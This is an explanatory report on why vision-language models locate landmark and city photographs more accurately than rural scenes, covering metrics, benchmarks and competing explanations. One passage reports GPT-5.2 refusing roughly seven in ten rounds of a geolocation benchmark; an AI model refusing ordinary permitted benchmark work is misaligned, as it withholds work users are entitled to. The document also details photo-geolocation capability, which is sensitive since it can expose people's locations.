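# Why vision-language models locate famous landmarks better than ordinary countryside

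## How a model guesses where a photo was taken, and how its error is measured

Image geolocation is the task of working out where a photograph was taken from what it shows, without using location data in the file. Journalists and forensic investigators do this by hand, as do players of GeoGuessr, an online game that shows a Google Street View scene and asks for a point on the map. Computer scientists have been trying to automate the task worldwide since 2008. General-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can now do it without being trained for it. They can usually locate a famous cathedral or a street full of shop signs, but they may place a plain country road on the wrong continent. Explaining that difference requires knowing how a model arrives at a place name and what researchers count as a miss.

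### From pixels to a place name

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides the work of a vision-language model into encoding, reasoning and decoding. An image encoder handles the first step. In the most common design, it cuts the photograph into small square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. At that patch size, a photograph 448 pixels on a side yields 784 patches. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, then adjusts each vector based on all the others, so that the vector for a patch of roof also reflects the wall and sky around it. Some models then reduce the number of vectors. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models merges the vectors from each two-by-two block of patches into one, which would reduce 784 vectors to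 196.

These vectors, or visual tokens, enter a language model together with the words of the question ("In which country is this?"). The language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the image, the question and whatever it has already produced:

p(answer | image, question) = p(t₁ | image, question) × p(t₂ | image, question, t₁) × …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the successive pieces of the answer. If "Portugal" is the likeliest continuation, "Portugal" is the guess. Coordinates come out the same way, as digits. No map enters into it.

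A vision-language model learns geography from captioned pictures and from text. The captioned pictures come from the web, in the millions or billions. Many models use an encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images to place each picture close to its own caption in a shared vector space. A picture of a wooden stave church whose caption mentions Norway links that roofline to the word "Norway", but a hillside captioned "Sunday walk" gives the model no place name to link to the scene. The language model has also learned a great deal about the world from text before it is given any images, so it can combine clues. Portuguese on a road sign and traffic on the left together suggest Mozambique, even if the model was never trained on a photograph of that road.

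Older systems either compared the photo with a database of pictures whose locations were known and returned the location of the closest match, or divided the Earth into cells and predicted which cell the photo came from. Kulkarni, Nayak and Shah (2024) note in *CityGuessr* that matching is more accurate at street level, but that nobody can build a database covering the whole world. Predicting a cell covers the globe easily, but it can't locate a photo more precisely than the size of the cell.

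*Revisiting IM2GPS in the Deep Learning Era* (Vo, Jacobs and Hays, 2017) reports that about half the successes of Im2GPS, the original matching system of 2008, came from finding the same scene in the database. The other half came from looser similarities in geology, architecture or land cover. With a photograph of an unremarkable field, a model usually has to infer the region from such similarities because it can't recognize the exact place.

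### What counts as an error

The simplest measure is country accuracy, the share of photographs for which the model names the right country. Bharadwaj, Vashist and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?*, ask each model for five countries in order of likelihood and count the first as its answer. They match names exactly, ignoring capitalization, so a correct country under an unlisted name counts as wrong. A larger problem with country accuracy is that countries vary so much in size that a guess 30 km away across the Luxembourg border is wrong, while a guess 3,000 km away is right if both places are in Russia.

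Researchers measure a guess's error as its distance over the Earth's surface from the true location. They then report the share of guesses that fall within fixed radii, usually 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km, which correspond very roughly to street, city, region, country and continent. In 2017, Vo and colleagues adopted these radii from earlier work, and *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (2026) still uses all five.

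GeoGuessr's own score offers a single number in place of five. The company does not publish its rule. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, a paper on a system built to play the game, give a close approximation:

score = 5000 × e^(−d / 1492.7)

where d is the error in kilometres. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and the score halves with about every 1,035 km of error. At the customary radii it works out as follows.

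| Error | Rough meaning of the radius | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | street | 4,997 |
| 25 km | city | 4,917 |
| 200 km | region | 4,373 |
| 750 km | country | 3,025 |
| 2,500 km | continent | 937 |

The score hardly separates the right street from the right city, and it hardly separates a bad miss from an absurd one either.

The last two measures are the ordinary averages, the median and the mean, and the choice between them matters a good deal. If a model makes five guesses with errors of 2, 5, 8, 40 and 6,000 km, the median, or middle value, is 8 km, while the mean is 1,211 km. Three of the five guesses fall within 25 km, and four fall within 200 km, with no more added at 750 km. The average GeoGuessr score is about 3,980, the same as for a single guess 340 km out. Someone who read only the median would not know that the model had put one photograph on the wrong continent. If the largest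 error were 12,000 km instead of 6,000 km, the mean would nearly double to 2,411 km, the average score would fall by less than 20 points, and the median would not change.

Real systems show a similar pattern. PIGEON, given 5,000 Street View locations, had a median error of 44 km and a mean of 252 km. All but 72 of its guesses, almost 99%, were within 2,500 km. The large errors matter most for a question about countryside, because a model can place most pictures very well and fail badly on a minority that have something in common. A median over the whole set will hide that minority. A median over the rural pictures alone would show more, and reporting their mean as well would show more still.

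Refusals can also distort a model's average score. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 23 models explore Street View scenes and then state coordinates, and gave zero points whenever a model produced no answer. On one set of 80 locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points, equivalent to an error of 2,076 km. All its zeros were refusals, which occurred in roughly seven rounds out of ten. In the rounds it answered, it averaged 4,324 points, equivalent to about 217 km. Those rounds may well have been easier, so that average may overstate its skill. But the average over all rounds reflects caution at least as much as skill, so 2,076 km is not the distance by which the model typically misses.

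### How much a photograph gives away

An image's localizability is how much information it holds about where it was taken, regardless of who or what is guessing. Some photographs, such as a close-up of a birthday cake, hold none. *OpenStreetView-5M*, by Astruc, Dufour and colleagues, describes four levels of localizability, from lowest to highest. Non-localizable images have no link to any place or are too blurred to analyse. Weakly localizable images carry only vague hints, such as the people and objects in an indoor scene. Localizable images hold enough for an informed guess. *OpenStreetView-5M* puts most street-level photographs in this group because they usually show climate, vegetation, buildings and road furniture. Most viewers can place the fourth kind, landmark images, at once.

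Astruc and colleagues inspected Im2GPS3k, one of the most widely used test sets, by eye and judged 35% of its images non-localizable on this scale. If that is right, a model that relied only on visual evidence could locate about 65% of the images and would need luck for the rest.

Yet PIGEOTTO, the version of PIGEON for ordinary photographs, placed 72% of Im2GPS3k within 750 km and 85% within 2,500 km. Even if it placed every localizable image correctly, about 7 points of the first figure and 20 of the second must have come from images judged to contain no location clues. The inspectors may have missed real clues. The model may also have benefited from learned patterns in where photographs tend to be taken, which help when the test set is geographically uneven. Vo and colleagues found that always answering "London" does far better than picking random points on the globe. Or the model may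 have memorized places from its training data. Haas and colleagues found that 58% to 77% of the locations in Im2GPS3k and three similar sets, depending on the set, lay within 100 metres of a training photograph. Astruc and colleagues worry that non-localizable test images reward methods that have memorized the biases of their training data.

One weakness of the scale is that "localizable" covers a wide range. Astruc and colleagues checked 4,500 images from their own collection and judged 96% localizable, including images of lonely roads. The label means that a viewer could make an informed guess, but it doesn't indicate whether that guess would be accurate to within 50 km or 1,500 km. Error also depends on how much of the scene the input shows. When Haas and colleagues gave a version of PIGEON one view of each location instead of four covering the full circle, its median error rose from 61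 to 131 km and its mean error from 316 to 877 km. Scores on single photographs are therefore not comparable with scores on panoramas, even for the same places.

### The test sets

Most of the evidence on landmarks and countryside comes from six image collections, which differ enough that an accuracy figure means little without the collection's name.

- **Im2GPS3k** holds about 3,000 Flickr photographs that Vo and colleagues took from the older Im2GPS collection, whose makers had already removed pictures with tags such as "concert", "birthday" or "pets", as *Visual and Object Geo-localization* (2021) recounts.
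- **YFCC4k** holds somewhat over 4,000 Flickr photographs drawn at random from YFCC100M, a general-purpose collection in which nearly 70% of images come from North America and Europe, according to the supplement to *OpenStreetView-5M* (2024).
- **GeoGuessr-50k** holds 49,997 Street View screenshots from 124 countries, about a fifth of them from the United States, with the game's compass and map still visible in the picture.
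- **CityGuessr68k** holds 68,269 clips from YouTube videos of people driving and walking through 166 cities in 91 countries; Bharadwaj and colleagues use the middle frame of each.
- **OpenStreetView-5M** holds 5.1 million street-level photographs from Mapillary, a site to which volunteers upload them, covering 225 countries and territories, with no training image within 1 km of a test image.
- **Google Landmarks**, in its second version, holds over 5 million pictures of more than 200,000 landmarks from Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia.

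The last of these tests landmark recognition, though geolocation researchers also use it for training and to build new tests. Its definition of "landmark" is very broad. *Google Landmarks Dataset v2* (Weyand, Araujo and colleagues, 2020) reports that 57% of its landmarks have ten pictures or fewer and that churches are by far the most common category. Few people from outside the area could name most of those churches. Every clip in CityGuessr68k comes from a city, so any scene in it that looks rural is probably a park or an outer suburb.

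The same model can score very differently on different test sets. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B named the right country for 75% of the photos in GeoGuessr-50k and 45% of those in a 50,000-image sample of OpenStreetView-5M. The OpenStreetView-5M sample includes at least 20 photos from each of 219 countries and territories. On GeoGuessr-50k, a program that always answered "United States" would score about 20%.

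### Shortcuts

A model can also do well on a test by using a shortcut, which is a rule that works on most training examples but fails when the usual link between cue and answer breaks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) aims to give a single account of a problem that researchers had long studied under other names, such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". Its stock example is an image classifier that recognizes cows on grass but fails when a cow is on a beach, because it learned to rely on the grass.

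They also showed the mechanism more clearly with a toy example, in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned to rely on position instead of shape. The first test did not reveal this because new examples from the same source as the training data preserve the accidental link between position and label along with the real one between shape and label. Only a test that breaks the accidental link can expose the shortcut.

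GeoGuessr players recognize Ghana by a strip of tape on the roof rack of the Street View car, visible in many of the images. This clue works only in Google's imagery. Astruc and colleagues tried to prevent models from relying on such clues by keeping each continuous run of images from one contributor entirely in either the training set or the test set. They acknowledge that images taken from the same car on different days may still appear in both.

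Landmarks are a harder case than tape because a landmark is good evidence of where a photograph was taken. A tower that looks like the Eiffel Tower is usually in Paris, so a model that relied on the tower alone would be right about nearly every such photograph in an ordinary test set. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) open *HoloGeo* with a photograph that such a model would get wrong, which shows the replica in Las Vegas. They blame such errors on correlations that models learn from web-scale data. We cannot tell from a model's accuracy on pictures of the real tower whether it weighs the tower against the rest of the scene or relies on the tower alone.

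## How large the gap is

Bharadwaj and colleagues made the most direct measurement of the urban–rural gap. In April 2026, they reported how often nine open models named the right country for about 168,000 photographs from GeoGuessr-50k, CityGuessr68k and OpenStreetView-5M. The models belong to the InternVL2.5, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL families and have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, which is small for models of the time.

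They used three models to sort that many pictures into urban and rural. CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google, compared each picture with the phrases "an urban city scene" and "a rural countryside scene" and chose the closer match. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B directly whether each picture was urban or rural. These three aren't fully independent of the models under test, because Qwen3-VL-4B is one of the nine and the three LLaVA models use CLIP as their image encoder. Averaging the results over the three sets of labels reduces any bias from this overlap.

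### Nine small models on three collections

The table gives the averages that Bharadwaj and colleagues report. Each cell holds urban accuracy, rural accuracy and, in brackets, the gap in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Model | GeoGuessr-50k | CityGuessr68k | OpenStreetView-5M |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-1B | 48.8 / 27.7 (21.1) | 46.9 / 30.1 (16.9) | 33.6 / 30.2 (3.4) |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 69.3 / 46.7 (22.6) | 57.6 / 34.9 (22.7) | 36.4 / 31.7 (4.7) |
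| InternVL2.5-8B | 74.5 / 58.4 (16.1) | 59.6 / 38.2 (21.5) | 38.2 / 36.3 (2.0) |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 46.5 / 34.4 (12.2) | 32.0 / 19.2 (12.8) | 19.6 / 17.4 (2.2) |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 42.8 / 30.7 (12.0) | 38.4 / 23.8 (14.6) | 22.3 / 18.8 (3.4) |
| LLaMA3-LLaVA-8B | 59.9 / 42.9 (17.0) | 40.7 / 26.1 (14.6) | 28.5 / 28.0 (0.5) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 82.6 / 67.8 (14.8) | 67.2 / 43.3 (24.0) | 51.0 / 46.1 (4.9) |
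| Qwen3-VL-4B | 83.8 / 68.5 (15.3) | 68.8 / 41.5 (27.3) | 51.3 / 44.8 (6.5) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.8 / 58.6 (21.3) | 68.3 / 41.8 (26.5) | 48.2 / 41.0 (7.2) |

Every model did better on urban scenes in every collection, but the size of the advantage depends far more on the collection than on the model. GeoGuessr-50k probably gives the fairest estimate, because it has plenty of both urban and rural scenes (the accuracy figures imply that about two-fifths are urban) and changing the labeller typically shifts the results by only a point or two. In that collection, Qwen3-VL-4B failed to identify the country in 16% of urban pictures and 32% of rural ones.

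CityGuessr68k has the largest gaps in the table but the least countryside. About 91% of it is urban by these labels, and the roughly 6,000 frames labelled rural are probably parks and outer suburbs, since all the clips come from cities. The labellers also disagreed about which frames were rural, and Qwen3-VL-4B's rural accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 points across labellers. The model's 27-point gap shows that it struggles with the less built-up parts of cities, which is a weaker finding than a gap between cities and countryside.

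On OpenStreetView-5M the gap nearly disappears. LLaMA3-LLaVA-8B scored 28.5% on urban scenes and 28.0% on rural ones. When Bharadwaj and colleagues counted an answer as right if the true country was among the model's five guesses, that model and LLaVA-Mistral-7B did slightly better on rural scenes. Poor labels may be part of the reason. Urban accuracy on this collection had a standard deviation of around 5 to 7 points across the three labellers, about as large as the largest gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that many Mapillary photographs show the edges of towns, which could be labelled urban or rural. If many rural pictures were labelled urban, the measured gap would be smaller than the real one.

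But noisy labels can't fully explain the narrower gap, because this collection's urban scenes were also much harder for the models. Qwen3-VL-4B's urban accuracy was 32.6 points lower on OpenStreetView-5M than on GeoGuessr-50k, while its rural accuracy was 23.7 points lower. The OpenStreetView-5M sample includes many towns in countries that GeoGuessr-50k leaves out, and a street in one of them may be little easier for a model to locate than a field.

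That points to a weakness in all three comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared all the urban pictures with all the rural ones without matching them by country. If the rural pictures in a collection come disproportionately from countries where the models do badly, some of the gap is due to the country rather than the rural setting. The bias could also run the other way, since a model that guesses "United States" when unsure will do well on rural pictures from a collection full of American roads.

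Accuracy also varies with the kind of countryside. Bharadwaj and colleagues sorted pictures by climate and vegetation, and kept only those on which all three labellers agreed. On GeoGuessr-50k, Qwen3-VL-4B named the right country for 74% of Mediterranean scenes and 52% of boreal (northern conifer forest) scenes. On OpenStreetView-5M, boreal scenes were the easiest, at 77% for the best model, and tropical scenes the hardest, at 21%. They attribute this to the fact that only a few countries have boreal forest, while the tropics contain dozens of countries that look alike. Even a model that recognizes the vegetation has many more countries to choose from in the tropics.

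### A larger model that does worse

Larger models usually do better. Among the InternVL2.5 models, overall accuracy on GeoGuessr-50k rises with size from 36% to 56% to 65%. But the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model scored 67.3% on that benchmark, behind the 4B at 74.8% and the 2B at 73.9%. It also came last of the three on OpenStreetView-5M, with 41.8% against 45.5% and 46.5%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe this deficit as consistent, but on CityGuessr68k the 8B model beat the 2B by just under a percentage point and trailed the 4B by half a point.

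They also ran the test a second time, making the models choose from a list of the countries in the collection. The 8B model then matched the 4B on CityGuessr68k and OpenStreetView-5M, trailed it by 4 points instead of 7.5 on GeoGuessr-50k, and beat the 2B on all three. So part of the 8B model's weakness seems to be in producing a country name that the exact-match scoring accepts. But the list also skewed the results. It cut the 2B model's score on OpenStreetView-5M from 46.5% to 29.9%, and the order of the names affected the answers.

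On GeoGuessr-50k, the 8B model scored 4 points lower than the 4B on urban scenes and 10 points lower on rural ones. Trouble with country names would not obviously lower rural scores more than urban ones, unless countries with awkward names supply more of the rural pictures. Whatever the cause, a model's size alone does not predict how well it will locate rural scenes.

### Landmarks, as the models label them

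Urban scenes and landmarks are different things, and Bharadwaj and colleagues measured only the first. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, looked at both. They built a benchmark called IMAGEO-Bench and ran ten models on it in August 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since surpassed. The benchmark has three parts:

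- a street set of 6,152 good-quality street-level photographs from 396 cities in 123 countries;
- a set of 2,929 pictures that Google Maps users took of restaurants, hotels, parks and other places in the United States, many of them indoors;
- a private set of 220 photographs that the researchers collected themselves and that had never been public.

Each model had to fill in a form before giving its coordinates. The form asked whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, whether it showed a street, a building or scenery, whether the setting was urban, suburban, rural or natural, and what landmarks were visible. Li and colleagues then used the answers to predict whether the model had named the right city. They fitted a logistic regression, which has the form

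P(right city) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is 1 if the picture has a given feature and 0 if it doesn't. A positive weight w means that success is more likely with the feature than without it when the other features stay the same. The feature multiplies the odds of success by e^w. A hypothetical weight of 0.69 would double the odds, so a model that gets the city right 40% of the time without the feature would get it right 57% of the time with it.

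On the street set, nearly all the models had positive weights for urban and outdoor scenes and for landmarks, and negative weights for rural, natural and indoor scenes. In a second regression, on the logarithm of the distance error, urban scenes likewise lowered the error and rural or natural ones raised it. This agreement is useful because the city measure is rather harsh. Half of o3's guesses on the street set were within 8.2 km of the true location, but only 42% counted as the right city. Many of the others must have landed in a neighbouring municipality, an easy mistake on the edge of a city.

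The landmark result is harder to interpret because the models supplied the labels. Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a landmark in 99.67% of images, against 41.77% for the other models. It found no landmark in only about 20 of the 6,152 street photographs, so its landmark weight, which was close to zero or negative, depends on comparing the rest with those 20. Even 42% is high for ordinary street scenes. Li and colleagues define a landmark as a unique structure or natural feature that marks a place, and the models evidently applied this definition to many things that few people could name.

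A deeper problem is that each model described the scene and guessed the location in a single answer. A model that recognizes a church in Riga is likely to report it as a landmark and also to name the right city. If it doesn't recognize the church, it may report no landmark and get the city wrong. The two answers would then be correlated even if the church was equally visible both times, and what looked like an effect of landmarks in the regression would really be an effect of recognition. The prompt may have made this worse, since its worked example was the Empire State Building. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the labellers judged whether a scene was urban without trying to say where it was, which avoids most of this problem.

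On the street set, these features also explain only 9% to 17% of the variance in the log of the error, depending on the model. On the American set, the weights on landmarks fell close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 4,350 of the street set's pictures urban, 998 suburban, 755 rural and only 48 natural. The negative weight on natural scenes therefore rests on too few pictures, though the one on rural scenes has a reasonable number behind it.

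### A small median and a large mean

On the street set, o3 had a median error of 8.2 km and a mean error of 288.1 km. As with PIGEON, large misses pull up the mean. Half of o3's guesses missed by 8.2 km or less, so the other half must have missed by about 570 km on average.

The other models that Li and colleagues tested show the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median error of 4.2 km and a mean of 216.3 km, while GPT-4.1 had a median of 10.5 km and a mean of 296.1 km. Weaker models had larger median and mean errors, such as 127 km and 840.3 km for Llama 4 Maverick. The pattern persists in later models. In *GeoAgent* (2026), where models could explore Street View scenes, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km, but its mean error was higher than GPT-5 Mini's 900 km.

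The weights on setting suggest that rural scenes contribute more than their share of the largest errors, but Li and colleagues don't give separate means for urban and rural pictures. Some of the largest errors may come from other settings, since a model could also place a photograph of an anonymous suburb on the wrong continent.

Results on the American set hint at how models guess when a picture contains few clues to its location. Li and colleagues plotted predicted longitudes against true ones and found that the predictions clustered towards the middle of the country, even for pictures taken near the coasts. They suggest that plants and climate give some idea of latitude, while little in most American scenes changes visibly from east to west. Guessing near the middle limits the largest possible error, though that may not be why the models do it.

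### Social-media photographs and street views

Another way to measure the gap is to compare pictures people post with those a camera takes automatically on a road. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) did this with 25 models, now also surpassed, in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. GPT-4.1 placed 61% of a set of social-media-like photographs within 1 km, but only 11.6% of 500 street-level images from OpenStreetView-5M even within 100 km. On the same two tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60% and 4%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50% and 9.6%.

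These drops are much bigger than any in the table of nine small models, but the two sets of images differ in nearly every way. About 85% of the social-media-like photographs contain text, and about half come from the United States. People chose what to photograph, often a restaurant front or a monument. The street images cover over 200 countries, and nobody composed them. Grainge and colleagues call them "urban" at one point and mention rural areas at another, but don't give separate results for urban and rural images. The comparison shows that models do much better on pictures with plenty of clues, but it doesn't separate the effects of landmarks, text and country.

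The same point is clearer in a comparison with the street set in IMAGEO-Bench, where GPT-4.1 placed half the photographs within 10.5 km. Those were also street-level images, some of them from Mapillary too, but Li and colleagues took theirs from a collection built around cities and removed those with blur or glare. The countryside might explain the rest of the difference. About 17% of the OpenStreetView-5M sample used by Bharadwaj and colleagues is urban, according to their labels. If GPT-4.1 placed 60% of those urban images within 100 km, they would account for roughly 10 of the 11.6 percentage points it scored overall, leaving almost no successes among the rural images. That isn't impossible, because 100 km is a demanding radius for a field, but image quality, choice of countries and the wording of the prompt also differed, and each probably played some part.

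Testing a model on photographs that have never been online rules out the possibility that it saw them in training. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, collected 100 such pictures from friends and their own phones, nearly all taken in Europe. The collection includes urban and rural scenes, with and without landmarks, so it could have been used to measure both gaps, but they report only overall scores. With a plain prompt, Gemini 3 Pro named the exact place or city for 66% of the pictures, came within 50 km for 78% and got the country right for 93%.

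These scores may rest on fewer than 100 pictures. Of the 108 percentages in the results, 105 are consistent with a set of 41 (27 out of 41 is 66%, and 38 out of 41 is 93%). The other three are all 58%, but 24 out of 41 rounds to 59%. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 70%, which a set of 41 can't produce, never occur. Di Gisi and colleagues say they removed many photographs for privacy reasons, which may explain the small number. With 41 pictures, the margin of error on the 66% is about 15 points either way, and splitting the pictures by landmark and setting would leave perhaps ten in each group.

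Individual cases don't all favour landmarks and cities. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a sandbar at Isla Holbox in Mexico and a double cove on Corfu, though neither had a building or sign. Both are popular places to take pictures, and the model's account of the sandbar mentions wooden posts that people often photograph there. The model did much worse with the harbour at Marzamemi, a village in Sicily. With one prompt, it guessed Tyre in Lebanon, nearly 1,900 km away, based on palm trees, warm light and an arched building with a flat roof. With another, it guessed Crete after mistaking a red building on a small island for a Greek chapel. The harbour had more man-made detail than the sandbar, but the details misled the model.

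### What a city offers besides landmarks

A photograph of an ordinary city street usually shows no landmark that many people could name, but it does show shop signs, number plates, road markings, bollards, traffic lights, house fronts and overhead wires. Many of these differ from country to country because of language or regulations. When Li and colleagues counted the words in o3's explanations, "sign", "street", "road", "lane" and "traffic light" were among the most frequent. A model could therefore do better in cities than in the countryside without using landmarks.

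Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, offer some evidence that models can locate photos without a famous landmark. They took 1,602 Street View images at random points near cities, with the camera pointed in a random direction, so few of the pictures can have been centred on anything famous. Each model explained its reasoning before guessing, and another model tagged the explanation with any of twelve kinds of clue. GPT-4o most often cited roads, street layout, architecture and vegetation. Recognizable landmarks were among the clues it cited least, yet it named the right country 83% of the time. In one example, it located a terraced street in Swansea to within 25 km using the brick and stone fronts, the narrow road, the house numbers and a parked Mini.

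Jay and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict the other evidence. For most kinds of clue, a model's average error on the pictures where it cited that clue was close to its average error overall, which appears to suggest that a photograph's contents matter little. Signs and written language were exceptions that helped both the models and human volunteers, while vegetation was common but hard to use.

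The contradiction is weaker than it looks, partly because of how the averages were calculated. Each explanation could have several tags, and the most common clues may have appeared in most explanations. GPT-4o's mean error over the whole set was 877 km. Suppose roads were tagged in 80% of its answers, and its mean error on those was 800 km. Its mean error on the remaining 20% would then be 1,185 km, almost 50% higher, but the figure for roads would be only 9% below the overall mean. An average over most of the pictures can't differ much from the average over all of them. This doesn't apply to rarely tagged clues, such as landmarks, but their averages depend on fewer pictures. Jay and colleagues also point out that the clues in a model's explanation may not be the ones it used.

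The set also has very little real countryside, since every image lies within about 10 km of a city of at least 50,000 people. One image, from Caucaia in Brazil, shows a road with palm trees, fences and open land, and GPT-4o placed it within 25 km too. But Caucaia is a large town on the edge of Fortaleza, so the result doesn't show how well the model would locate a road 200 km inland. Other benchmarks are even more urban. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ERGeoBench*, sampled their street views from within 5 km of the centres of the world's most populous cities to ensure "high information density". A model can score well overall on such a set and still do poorly on farmland, because the set contains hardly any.

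Separating the effect of landmarks from the effect of cities would take four groups of pictures: city streets with and without a landmark, and rural scenes with and without one. Comparing accuracy across the groups would show whether a famous mountain is easier to locate than an ordinary high street, and how much a landmark helps when there are already signs to read. None of these studies reports accuracy for all four groups. They support a gap of roughly 12 to 23 points in country accuracy between urban and rural Street View pictures for small open models, but how much of that gap landmarks explain is much less certain.

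They also don't measure the gap today. Newer models have overtaken all those that named places from the private photographs, including the strongest, Gemini 3 Pro, and the newest can do well without a landmark to start from. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged a score equivalent to an error of 141 km on 80 locations chosen by Mao and colleagues, which ranged from city centres to rural roads and had no famous landmark in the opening view. That average combines the rural roads with the city centres, so there could still be a substantial gap between them.

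## Four explanations of the gap

Researchers explain the gap in four ways. Models may rely too heavily on one striking clue, rural photographs may contain too little information, the training data may include too few rural places, or current models may still lack the necessary perception and knowledge. Few researchers defend only one of these explanations. Li and colleagues write that models depend on visual anchors, but they also attribute low accuracy in some regions to sparse training data and ambiguous scenery. The explanations suggest different remedies, so it matters how much of the gap each one accounts for.

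### Over-reliance on one clue

Zhou and colleagues state this view most exactly. They define landmark bias as giving too much weight to visually striking landmarks and too little to other geographic features, which makes a model confident and wrong when the landmark is ambiguous, copied or misleading. One of their examples is a statue of the Loch Ness Monster in Newport, United States. The monster is associated with Scotland, so a model has to use the rest of the scene to find the right location. Their claim covers more than monuments, because they also count signs, landforms and evidence of climate as landmarks.

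They don't object to models using landmarks, which does no harm if the landmark really is where it seems to be. The problem is a landmark that leads the model away from a place the rest of the picture supports.

Taken literally, this explains errors on pictures that contain something like a landmark, but not errors on bare fields. It could even make the urban–rural gap smaller, because misleading landmarks would mostly lower scores in cities. Li and colleagues' conclusion that models rely on "visual anchors, not holistic understanding" helps explain the errors on bare fields. They noticed that o3's explanations made little use of vegetation, climate or terrain. A model that usually succeeds by finding one decisive clue is under little pressure to learn to combine many weak ones, and a country road may offer only weak ones.

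A rural look could also mislead a model. According to *AI Sees Your Location* (2025), models often assign modern or urban scenes to developed countries and rural or suburban ones to developing countries. A model with this bias would misplace a photo of a farm track in a developed country, even if the photo contained no landmark.

### Missing information

*Around the World in 80 Timesteps* (Dufour, Picard and colleagues, 2024) compares three pictures. A featureless beach could be almost anywhere. A close-up of a kangaroo narrows the location to Australia, but no further. The Eiffel Tower can be placed to within metres. Because pictures differ this much, Dufour and colleagues argue against answering with a single point, and they built a system that gives a probability for every point on Earth. They measure localizability by the entropy of that distribution. Entropy rises as the probability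 spreads over more places, so it would be high for the beach and very low for the tower.

On this view, many of the large rural errors are unavoidable. If similar wheat fields exist in France, Ukraine and Kansas, any guesser will sometimes pick the wrong one and miss by thousands of kilometres. Bharadwaj and colleagues blame low tropical scores on the number of countries that look alike. To try to separate excusable mistakes from arbitrary ones, they found the five most similar pictures in the collection for each wrong answer and checked whether any came from the country the model had predicted. For a Malaysian scene that a model placed in Singapore, all five lookalikes came from Singapore, but for another that it placed in Brazil, none came from Brazil.

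The main objection is that plain scenes often contain more clues to their location than they seem to. Astruc and colleagues judged nearly all their street-level photographs localizable. *Scaling Image Geo-Localization to Continent Level* (2025) describes a specialist system that could locate rural pictures from western Europe to within 200 metres, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates were generally less precise.

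It is also hard to separate how much information an image contains from how much the guesser knows. *Leveraging Selective Prediction for Reliable Image Geolocation* (2021) acknowledges that whether people call an image localizable depends on which places they recognize. It instead defines an image as localizable if its own model can place it within a chosen distance. Under that definition, a photograph becomes more localizable as the model learns more. A failure could then mean either that the picture lacks information or that the model lacks the knowledge to use it.

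### Exposure

Famous places have an advantage because models learn what places look like from captioned pictures, and people photograph famous places constantly and usually name them in the caption. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, suspect that models locate iconic scenes easily partly because those scenes were in the training data. The captions seem to matter too, since Locatelli and colleagues found more location information inside models trained on captioned images than inside most models trained on images alone. A country road may have few pictures and few informative captions.

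Grainge and colleagues attribute the weak results on street-level images to the make-up and biases of the training data rather than the design of the models. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise call rural weakness a "data-coverage issue", because fine-tuning one small model helped it more on rural scenes than on urban ones. Even web photographs that contain clues to their location give rural places little coverage, and Astruc and colleagues note that the ones people can locate usually come from tourist spots.

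Caption counts give some idea of the imbalance. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) found that the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supplied 48% of the English captions in their sample that named a place. Because they counted by country, their figures could help explain why a model does better on a road in Kansas than on one in Chad, but not why it does better on Chicago than on rural Kansas.

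Combinations of concepts may be even scarcer. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that accuracy depends on how strongly two concepts are associated in the training data, as well as on how common each one is. The data may include many pictures of gravel roads and many of Slovakia, but hardly any of gravel roads in Slovakia.

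### Immaturity

The most optimistic explanation is that the gap reflects the limits of present models and will shrink as they improve. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, gives the best support for this. Anthropic's Mythos models located social-media photographs much more accurately than its Opus 5 model, and Anthropic thinks the improvement came from better vision and world knowledge.

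One of its examples is a photograph of the Stags Head pub in Cape Town, which Mythos 5 located correctly. Opus 5 and the smaller Sonnet 5 both focused on a better-known Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet then answered Wellington, and Opus, still unsure, answered Melbourne. Anthropic presents the case as a difference in knowledge and vision, but it also fits other explanations. The weaker models gave too much weight to a famous name, and their training data probably contained more about the New Zealand pub than the Cape Town one.

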